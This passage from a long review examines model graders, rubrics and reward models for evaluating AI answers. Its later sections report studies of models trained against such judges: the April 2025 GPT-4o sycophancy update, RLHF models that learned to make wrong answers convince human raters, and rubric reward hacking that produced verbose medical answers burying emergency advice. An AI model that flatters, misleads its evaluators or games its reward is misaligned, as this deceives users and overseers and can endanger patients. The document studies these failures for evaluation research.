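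Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that model graders at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers, had flagged 140,000 failures in six months, and that a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. For most kinds of failure, the team began running the same model several times and raising an alarm only if every run found a failure. They also switched some of the graders to new models and rewrote rubrics to ignore minor or debatable faults.

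On 2,482 test cases, total alarms fell from 4,002 to 88, while true alarms rose from 24 to 43. False alarms fell by about 99%. Requiring unanimity across more runs can only remove alarms, apart from luck, so the new models or rubrics must have found the additional failures. Thirty of the 43 true alarms came from two graders that each used only a single run, one checking for broken formatting and the other for answers that stopped too early.

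The grader that checked whether an answer covered everything the user had asked for raised an alarm only if five runs of GPT-5.4 all agreed, yet all 20 of its alarms were false. Running a model several times removes its random mistakes, but the model can still misunderstand the task in the same way every time.

Requiring every run to agree also makes it easier to miss real failures. If one run catches 90% of them and the runs are independent, all five will agree on only 59%. The team tested the new system on 570 invented examples of severe failures, and it caught them all. But they had designed those examples to be unmistakable, so the result is weak evidence that the system would catch subtler failures. When a failure is too dangerous to miss, a developer could instead send the answer to a person if any run flags it.

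## Can a model grade in place of human raters?

A model grader resembles both the formulas and the experts that Meehl compared. It costs little to run and gives nearly the same mark to the same answer every time, as a formula does. Like an expert, though, it reads the whole answer and reaches a verdict in a way nobody can see. So we can't predict from Meehl's finding whether model graders will do better or worse than the people they replace.

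### Is a model grader a formula?

In OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a study of essay marking at three British universities, three models marked the same 100 essays repeatedly over five days. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Few human raters are that consistent. Grove and colleagues counted early artificial intelligence among their formulas, and by that standard a model that grades with fixed settings and instructions is also a formula.

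Formulas did well in the older studies because they applied the same weights to every case, and because those weights at least counted each factor in the right direction. A model grader can also apply one standard to every answer, but we have to check that the standard favors better answers. Tuned weights came from records of past outcomes, whereas a general-purpose model learns what makes a good legal memo from its training text and feedback, which seldom include records of which memos later caused trouble.

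A model grader also does both of the jobs that Kuncel and colleagues wanted to divide between people and formulas. It finds the evidence in an answer and then combines it, so a bad mark could come from either step. OpRaise tried 27 sets of instructions for each model, varying how much of the marking scheme the model saw and whether it scored the essay as a whole or in parts, and found that accuracy depended partly on which set was used. Two developers who use the same model with different instructions may therefore be grading by different rules.

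### Copying the judge

A reward model usually learns only from its raters' choices, with no independent record of which answer was better, so it copies them much as Goldberg's formulas copied psychologists. It can pick up much more complex habits than Goldberg's weighted sums could. It also learns from many raters at once, which averages out quirks that only a few of them have.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In 800 pairs, the worse answer has an obvious mistake, and a rater picks the better answer 75% of the time. In the other 200, the mistake is subtle and the worse answer is longer, and a rater picks the better answer only 40% of the time. A typical rater judges about 680 pairs correctly. A reward model that perfectly learns which answer most raters choose in each situation would judge all 800 obvious pairs correctly and all 200 subtle ones incorrectly.

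The copy is 12 percentage points more accurate than the raters overall, but on subtle mistakes its accuracy is zero, compared with the raters' 40%. It has removed their noise, including the noise that sometimes led them to the right answer by luck. A real reward model would show a smaller overall gain and a smaller loss on subtle mistakes, but a developer who checked only overall accuracy would still miss that loss.

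Developers can also deliberately copy the judgment of a few experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds such graders, did this for answers about the news. Its staff interviewed senior experts about real model answers, asking what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. The staff then turned the interviews into written standards, had other experts label examples by those standards, and adjusted a model grader until it reproduced the labels.

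This grader judges an answer's sources by sorting them into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flagging state-controlled outlets. A formula written by the experts then turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100. Goldfarb and colleagues use ordinary code for steps that need no judgement, so the model labels the sources and a fixed rule combines the labels, much as Meehl's followers recommended.

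The researchers compared this grader with two others that used rubrics written by coding agents, one by Claude Code and one by Codex. Each agent worked from a brief description of the task and some examples without expert labels.

| Agreement with the experts | Grader built on experts' standards | Codex's own rubric | Claude Code's own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of individual sources (rank correlation) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
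| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ranking of whole answers by their sources (rank correlation) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The comparison in the second row favours the first grader, because the experts counted any commercial or informal source as bad and the coding agents had no way of knowing that. The study therefore shows that a grader can learn an organisation's rules, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the rules are good. Testing the rules would require checking whether answers with better source scores contain fewer errors. Without that check, we can't tell whether this grader outperforms the experts it imitates, as Goldberg's copy did.

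Agreement about whole answers was also weak, even for the grader that had learned the experts' standards. Each answer's score was the average of its citations' scores. If most answers mix strong and middling sources, their averages will be close together, and a few wrong labels could change the answers' ranking.

### How closely do graders match people?

In 2024, Wei and colleagues made an early claim that model graders could beat human raters. Their system, SAFE, split long answers into separate claims and checked each one with Google searches. It agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then did their own review of 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76.

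SAFE beat crowd workers, but Hosking's experiment on factual errors suggests that this is a low standard. The comparison was also uneven, because the crowd workers had checked claims against Wikipedia while SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web. SAFE showed that a thorough procedure could replace hurried checking, but a professional fact-checker with the same search engine might have done much better.

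More recent comparisons use better-qualified people. HealthBench, a test of medical advice, includes doctors' verdicts on whether answers meet particular requirements. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, five graders matched the majority of the doctors on 70% to 80% of these verdicts. On OpenAI's GDPval (2025), which tests models on professional work products, an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71%.

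How well people agree with each other is usually the fairest benchmark for how well a grader agrees with them. Rao and Callison-Burch used six collections of ratings on a scale, with several human raters for each item. On four of them, four graders on average agreed with the raters' pooled score better than a single rater agreed with the other raters' pooled score, and on a fifth they did about as well. On the sixth, a set of essays by people learning English, the graders' chance-corrected agreement was 0.18 and the raters' was 0.50. Nearly half of the pooled scores for those essays fell midway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, which probably made the graders look harsher than they were.

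Two crude rules from the same study deserve more attention than they got. One predicted the same level for every answer in HelpSteer2, the collection of rated answers that Zhang and colleagues used to study disagreement. It exactly matched people's ratings 60% of the time, whereas the three language models did so 39% to 55% of the time. The other rule judged answers to everyday questions only by whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written them. It matched people's ratings 68% of the time, and no grader did significantly better or worse.

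These rules would be useless for choosing between two answers by ChatGPT. They also benefit from information about which ratings are common, which nobody gave the graders. But they show that a grader can match most human ratings without judging the answers well. A developer should therefore measure how well a rule that ignores the text does before treating 65% or 70% agreement as good.

### Business advice graded twice

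The fullest recent comparison is *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026). Forty-seven business specialists wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do. Six models answered the questions, averaging about 7,500 words per answer. Two experts marked every answer against the checklist, scored it from 1 to 5 on five general qualities such as reasoning and practicality, and ranked the six answers to each question. Another model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, then graded the answers in the same way.

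| Model that wrote the answers | Average quality score, experts | Average quality score, grader | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

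The grader's checklist figure was close to the experts' only for Fable 5, in the first row. For the other five models, it was between 4 and 11 percentage points too low. Relative to the length of each scale, the grader's average distance from the experts was about the same on the checklist and on general quality, at 6% or 7%, so the table doesn't support using a grader in place of experts for one but not the other. Even for Fable 5, the grader and the experts may have ticked different items and still reached similar totals.

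The grader ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did on both measures, and some developers need only the ranking. But it exaggerated the gaps between the models, so a developer who relied on it would overestimate the best model's lead over the worst.

On individual questions, the grader agreed with a single expert more closely than two experts agreed with each other. Kendall's rank correlation between the grader's and one expert's quality rankings of the six answers was 0.48, compared with 0.35 between the two experts. On the checklist the figures were 0.51 and 0.43. Arnal and colleagues call this an artefact of the grader's more widely spread scores. That seems unlikely, because spreading out the scores doesn't change the order of the answers except by breaking ties. A likelier explanation is that the grader was less noisy than the experts, as Goldberg's copies were.

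Their stronger objection is that experts who disagree about a business plan may each have seen a real risk, and a single grader's consistent verdict doesn't show that disagreement. A developer who wants to know whether specialists would disagree still has to ask several of them.

The researchers also tried ROUGE, an old formula that measures how much of its wording an answer shares with a reference answer, on 32 questions for which an expert had written the reference. ROUGE's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the average of two experts' quality scores, while the correlation between the two experts was only 0.29. Averaging two people's scores makes them less noisy, and adjusting for this lowers ROUGE's correlation with a single expert to about 0.30. ROUGE therefore seems to have agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did.

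This comparison is rough, because the experts' figure comes from all 413 questions and ROUGE had an expert's answer to compare with. ROUGE also gave three of the six models the same average. But the comparison shows that one expert's quality score for a 7,500-word answer is a poor predictor of another's.

### What graders like too much

OpRaise's main test gives reason not to assume that consistent marks are accurate. The team collected 761 psychology essays that 125 students submitted for their degrees, and compared the official marks with a weighted average of the three models' marks. It chose the instructions for each model by testing different versions on a fifth of the essays.

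| University | Same degree class | Average difference in marks (out of 100) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

Human markers, too, often agree only moderately about essays, and OpRaise judged the Cambridge result close to what two people would achieve. The gap between universities is more worrying for anyone who hopes to test a grader once and use it everywhere. The students, assignments and marking habits all differed, so the study can't show which of them caused it.

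The models gave lower marks than people did to the essays people liked best, and higher marks to the essays people liked least. OpRaise treats this as a bias toward the middle, but some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect grader. Essays with an official mark of 75 probably include some that deserved 70 but were marked generously, so the average mark they deserved is below 75.

Noise also widens the spread of human marks. If two human markers' scores have a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance in their marks is noise. A grader with no noise would then have a spread $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71%, as wide as theirs. The models' spreads ranged from 47% to 82% of the human spread. The wider ones may be no narrower than they should be, but Gemini's 47% at Cambridge looks too narrow, particularly since the universities had moderated the official marks, which should have removed some noise.

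Noise can't so easily explain why the models' marks depended on writing style. The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used more varied words, had more complex sentences or linked ideas more explicitly. The effects were small, but human marks had almost no relationship with any of these features. Noise alone would have weakened the relationships in the human marks, but not made them nearly disappear. The three models' marks also agreed much better with each other than with the human marks, and averaging them couldn't remove a preference they shared.

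Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, seem to have found the opposite about length. They assumed that a grader's underlying score for an answer is a rescaled version of people's score plus an adjustment for features $x_1$, $x_2$ and so on:

$$Z_{\text{grader}} = \beta\,Z_{\text{people}} + \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots$$

If $\gamma_1$ is zero, the grader and people reward the first feature equally. If it is negative, the grader rewards it less. The researchers fitted this model to six graders, all now old, using a set of scored answers and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users chat with two anonymous models and pick the better reply. The adjustment for length was negative for every grader on both datasets. On Chatbot Arena, the graders also rewarded creative, engaging answers less than users did, and bold text more.

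The two results are compatible because each compares graders with a different group of people. Users of a chat website tend to like long replies, so a grader that likes them slightly less will seem to favour brevity. University examiners take little notice of length, so the same grader would seem to favour long essays when compared with them. To interpret a reported length bias, we need to know whose judgement was the standard. The Chatbot Arena graders might even have judged quality more accurately than the users did.

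Fitting this sort of adjustment can also correct a grader with few human judgements. Maia Polo and colleagues used between 20 and 320 answers that people had judged to rescale a grader's verdicts, without adjusting for any features, and the rescaled verdicts predicted new human judgements better. The correction brings the grader's verdicts closer to those people's judgements, including their mistakes.

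### Published papers against model imitations

Professional writers and graders may disagree even more about what good writing is. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes an experiment in which Meta researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Model graders then compared the two versions in both orders. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on whether Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 did the writing and the grading.

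The result was more lopsided when GPT-5.6 wrote a grading rubric for each task, with the model's section scoring higher every time. According to the researchers, these rubrics rewarded breadth and smooth prose and penalised deliberate omissions. An introduction that mentions every result will meet more criteria than one that explains the main result well. The rubrics for the lawyers' memos stressed completeness, so they may have had a similar weakness.

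The experiment assumes that the published sections were better. That is plausible, because specialists wrote them about their own work, but many published introductions are poor. Novaknown reports 38 human judgements from the project, but none tested this assumption, because all of them compared a model before and after training. The essay *On Slop* includes a small direct test, in which its author ranked human-written passages against a model's rewrites without knowing which was which. The author preferred the human text 90% of the time, while a model grader preferred it 5% of the time. One person's taste proves little about quality, but a gap that wide matters if the grader is meant to reproduce that person's judgements.

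The Meta team then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the original sections scored higher. On five papers held back from this process, the originals went from 4.2 points behind to 2.8 points ahead over seven rounds. The new rubrics may describe good scientific writing or just habits that distinguish people from current models. Testing the rubrics on good and bad introductions written by people could show which.

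### Adding up the grader's verdicts

Developers who give a model a rubric must decide whether the model should judge each item and a computer add up the verdicts, or whether the model should read the whole list and give one score. Meehl asked a similar question about clinicians, which was whether the clinician or a formula should combine the facts about a patient.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried both ways while training a small model to answer medical and scientific questions. In the first, GPT-4o-mini decided whether an answer met each item, and a formula turned the verdicts into a score:

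$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ was 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. If a list had one essential, one important and one optional item, an answer that missed only the important one would score $1.3/2.0$, or 0.65. In the second method, the grader received the same list, with each item's importance stated in words, and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

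The single score produced the better-trained models overall, but the two methods didn't combine the same evidence. The formula received only a yes or no for each item, while a grader giving an overall score could allow for a half-met requirement or a mistake the rubric didn't cover. The researchers also picked the formula's weights by hand. On the medical test, GPT-4o-mini was used both to train the models and to grade the finished ones, so a model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scored highly had an advantage. The multiple-choice science test had an answer key, so it avoids this last problem but not the others.

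A fair version of Meehl's test would compare adding up a set of item verdicts by formula with having the grader weigh the same verdicts. *Rubrics as Rewards* doesn't make this comparison, but it does show that a rubric can help a grader's overall judgement. Gunjal and colleagues showed pairs of medical answers to model graders of various sizes. In each pair, one answer was approved by practitioners and the other was altered to make it worse. Every grader picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than without one, and the smaller models improved most.

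Splitting a judgement into parts can also draw attention to the wrong things. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave graders a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference fully supported the candidate. A candidate that left out part of the reference counted as only partly supported. Some graders judged the candidate as a whole, some split it into claims and checked each one against the reference, and some split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the candidate.

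| Accuracy on ambiguous questions with several answers | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate into claims | 78% | 57% | 55% |
| Judge the candidate as a whole | 85% | 72% | 70% |
| Split the reference into claims | 98% | 93% | 87% |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims did worst because every claim in an incomplete answer can be correct, and checking them doesn't reveal what is missing. Splitting the reference answer amounts to writing a checklist of what the candidate should contain. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the faults were false statements rather than omissions, and checking the candidate's claims did at least as well as judging the answer whole.

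The test favoured the winning method because Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping half of the reference's points, then asked graders to compare them with the reference. When Zhang labelled 60 of these answers by hand, using a looser standard of completeness, the top two methods swapped places. A developer therefore needs to know how much an omission matters before choosing what to split.

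### Do the weights matter?

If a formula combines the item verdicts, someone must still decide how many points each item carries. Dawes's work on equal and random weights suggests that this choice should matter little, and a test by Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, supports this. They kept the rubric items and the grader's verdicts the same and changed only the arithmetic. The simplest scheme weighted each item by an importance score from 1 to 5 that a model had assigned. The other three grouped the items under headings, applied a further weighting method from earlier research, or did both. The four schemes picked the better answer 72.2% to 73.2% of the time with one grader and 71.3% to 73.3% with another.

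Qian and colleagues didn't try plain equal weights, so this isn't quite Dawes's test, but it does suggest that developers would gain more by improving the item verdicts. The researchers also edited answers that met every requirement so that each broke exactly one. Two graders identified that item, and no others, only 27% and 34% of the time. This test is strict, because a single wrong verdict fails it. A grader that was right 90% of the time on each of ten items would pass only 35% of the time, but all its small errors would still affect the rubric total.

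Equal points also don't guarantee equal influence. Some graders report how sure they are that an answer meets an item, instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose a grader typically gives 0.9 to answers that meet the first item and 0.1 to those that don't, but only 0.6 and 0.4 for the second item. Meeting the first item then adds 0.8 to an answer's total and meeting the second adds 0.2, although both carry the same number of points. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this difference the item's gain:

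$$\Delta_k = E[D_k \mid \text{item } k \text{ met}] - E[D_k \mid \text{item } k \text{ not met}]$$

The natural remedy for unequal gains is to rescale the scores so that every item has a gain of 1. Fan and colleagues tried this with a small model as the grader, using the true verdicts on each item to get the rescaling exactly right. They measured how often the total scores put a whole group of answers in the correct order, with answers that met more items ranked higher. Rescaling lowered that share from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

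Rescaling did harm because a small gain often means that the grader is poor at distinguishing answers that meet the item from answers that don't. Giving the second item in the example a gain of 1 requires multiplying its scores by five, which also multiplies their random errors by five. Without rescaling, the items that the grader scored least decisively had less influence. This worked better even though the researchers had defined the correct order by counting every item equally.

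Yes-or-no verdicts did much worse, ordering only 31.4% of the groups in the first dataset correctly, less than half the figure for the original scores. Many of the totals were tied, and Fan and colleagues counted a tie as a failure whenever one answer met more items than the other. A formula may therefore lose to a grader's overall score because the item scores were reduced to yes or no before they were added, which could partly explain the result in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

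An explicit sum also makes grading errors easier to trace, which these accuracy figures don't measure. Yang and colleagues could trace GPT-5.4's faulty ranking of the legal memos to the penalties because the grader had recorded every award and deduction. With only a single score out of ten for each memo, they could have seen that the order was wrong but not why.

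## What happens when a model is trained to please the judge?

Training a model on a judge's scores changes the answers being judged. Developers repeatedly adjust the model to write more of what the judge scores highly, including anything the judge scores highly by mistake. By contrast, GPT-5.4's penalties put the legal memos in the wrong order but couldn't change the memos, which another model had already written. Burgess's parole formula also scored prisoners on records they could no longer change, such as their work history.

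A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may fail on answers that training has shaped to score well with it. Suppose a grader's only mistake is giving its highest marks to answers that cite a certain kind of invented study. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 does this, a test on a few hundred answers will probably miss the problem. Now suppose the model writes 1,000 answers to a question and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. There is a 63% chance that at least one answer cites such a study, in which case the developer will keep an answer that does. With 5,000 answers, the chance is 99%. Training doesn't usually choose from so many answers, but it reinforces answers that exploit the grader's mistakes whenever the model produces them.

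### A slight preference for agreement

A sycophantic model seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowd workers' choices between answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then found the weights that best predicted people's choices, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists' judgments. The weighted sum predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people chose, though they also favoured truthful answers.

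No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. That sounds harmless, but training can amplify it. Suppose agreeing with the user raises an answer's chance from 50% to 56% against an otherwise equal answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward gap $\Delta r$ of $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $p$ is the share of answers that agree with the user, the model with the best balance of reward and penalty satisfies

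$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}\; e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

A weak preference among raters for agreement can lead to a model that agrees most of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a model that agreed 30% of the time before training will agree 83% of the time afterwards, and if $\beta$ is 0.05, 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this, and agreeable answers usually differ from others in ways that also affect the reward.

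Sharma and colleagues found mixed changes in Claude 2's sycophancy during training. It became more likely to tailor its feedback on a text to the user's stated opinion and to repeat a user's mistakes. But picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made another model repeat mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before this stage of training began, so the reward can't have been the only cause.

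The researchers also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored an answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still won 45% of the time. The test was severe because each false answer was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on the hard misconceptions.

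Later data suggest that the preference for agreement depends heavily on who is rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points among Chatbot Arena's users and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a newer collection with raters from five countries. When users made moral claims that the model graded as invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement. The questions and instructions also differed, so the raters' nationality may not explain the gaps.

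A model grader with careless instructions can also push a model towards agreeing with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 values and, separately, on rubrics for the opposite of each value. The first set of models wrongly agreed with users more often, by 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps and 3.0 points after 1,000. They had picked these values because they expected them to cause problems. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

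### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

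OpenAI's routine tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' reactions, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

The trial with users was a poor check because it measured their approval, which was also part of the reward. The testers' unease was the kind of vague feeling that Grove and Meehl advised experts not to act on, but this time it was justified. One case can't show how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, so it doesn't prove that developers should always trust testers over the figures, but it is a good reason to investigate their concerns before release. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when trials with users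 go well.

Newer models differ widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed messages to elicit undeserved agreement and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. The models' rates of wrongly agreeing ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so modern training doesn't have to produce a sycophantic model. Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the much older GPT-4o mini. Because the messages were artificial, these rates are weak evidence of how often models flatter people in ordinary use.

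### Wrong answers that become more convincing

People can often recognise flattery when they look for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes factual errors harder to find. They trained two models of about seven billion parameters, both now old, and had people judge 250 answers from before training and 250 from after.

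In the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers ran this task with two reward models, one trained on careful human verdicts about the same kind of argument and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. The model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote simple tests.

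| | Raters' error rate before training | After | Wrong answers that raters approved before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' real accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. In the first row, raters did worse than a coin toss after the models were trained. They were still taking care, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs the models wrote after training.

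The trained model invented more plausible quotations and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its programs were harder to read. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first of the three to five tests a student wrote, but after training they could pass them all.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim, though they call their own evidence partial. If they are right, we can't use the original study to estimate how often ordinary training makes models misleading. But the raters still missed more of the errors in the answers they saw, so the results suggest that answers shaped by a faulty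 reward can fool people who had no part in the training.

### How training exploits a rubric

A model can learn to exploit a rubric as well as a rater's approval, even though each rubric item covers something specific. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model in training can exploit both the grader's mistakes and the rubric's omissions.

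Researchers trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward. A panel of three leading models that played no part in the training checked the scores. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two training graders, agreed with the panel on 83% of rubric items. Of the items that GPT-4o-mini newly credited as training went on, all three panel members rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. Items that switch from "no" to "yes" are often borderline, so some errors are normal, and the rise matters more than the level. With the stronger grader, the share rejected by all three stayed between 15% and 21%.

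Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They credited answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, read claims into answers that never made them, or accepted passages that were on the right topic but didn't make the right point.

Using a stronger grader didn't make up for what the rubric left out. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of questions, but without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the points in these rubrics were for including something, and only 9% were for avoiding a fault. Even a rubric writer who lists the facts an answer needs can't list every way it might mislead someone.

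### When easy points make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) partly blames the usual reward, the weighted sum that Gunjal and colleagues used, because points from one item can make up for failing another.

Suppose someone asks about crushing chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining possible causes, 2 for describing hospital tests and 2 for defining medical terms. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 7/12, while one that only tells them to call an ambulance scores 5/12. If the urgent decision is hard for the model to get right and the explanations are easy, training will mostly teach it to explain.

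The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical rubrics with this reward, then scored its answers on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage, the share of points earned on detailed checklists, rose from 26.6% to 32.1%. Appropriateness, measured on separate items physicians wrote about whether the answer suited the situation, fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' items, including one about not burying advice to seek emergency care in too much text.

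The flaw was visible before any training. The researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and scored them again. Naming a concrete medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, which was no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. Any developer could run this test on a rubric before training.

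The proposed repair is to put related items into groups and give credit for a group only if an answer meets everything in it. If $s_i$ is 1 when an answer meets item $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and group $k$ carries the combined points $W_k$ of its items, the reward becomes

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

In the chest pain example, the ambulance and the causes could form one group worth 8 points, and the tests and definitions another worth 4. The dangerous answer, which omits the ambulance, then falls from 7/12 to 4/12. But it still scores higher than the answer that mentions only the ambulance, which falls to zero. Grouping also doesn't prevent points in one group from making up for failure in another.

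In the full method, ProRubric, a model rewrites each group as a short description that includes a condition for failing an answer, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares ProRubric with other changes to the training.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with an added item on answering what the user asked | 34.2 | 33.7 |
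| Same items in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a grader with the same list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, with a moderate penalty for drifting | 48.0 | 30.5 |

Grouping the rubric items without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how the item scores are combined clearly matters. But adding a single item about relevance recovered nearly as much, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics leave out important things. ProRubric did no better than a grader's overall score, and both left the model far below where it started. ProRubric worked best with a drift penalty, but the same penalty barely helped the weighted sum, which reached only 27.9 for appropriateness.

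The researchers avoided the problem when they trained another copy of the model to imitate example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3. This may be because choosing the best of six optimizes for the score much less than hundreds of rounds of training do, but the examples may also just have been good answers. This model also got worse at multiple-choice medical and science questions.

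A model grader produced all of these scores, and no person compared the trained models' answers. The grader agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other on a separate set of medical answers. Training with the weighted sum lowered scores on a broader measure of appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue, but raised them in writing.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule that sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential item. With the ambulance as the only essential item, the answer that omits it scores zero and the answer that mentions nothing else keeps its 5/12. This matches most people's judgement better than grouping does. But it can slow learning, because if every attempt at a question fails the essential item, they all score zero and the model has nothing to learn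 from. The rule was one of several changes that together raised a model's average on image-based tests by about one to two points over training on final answers alone, so its contribution is unclear. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out random items at each training step to stop a model from relying on a fixed template.

### Automatic checks

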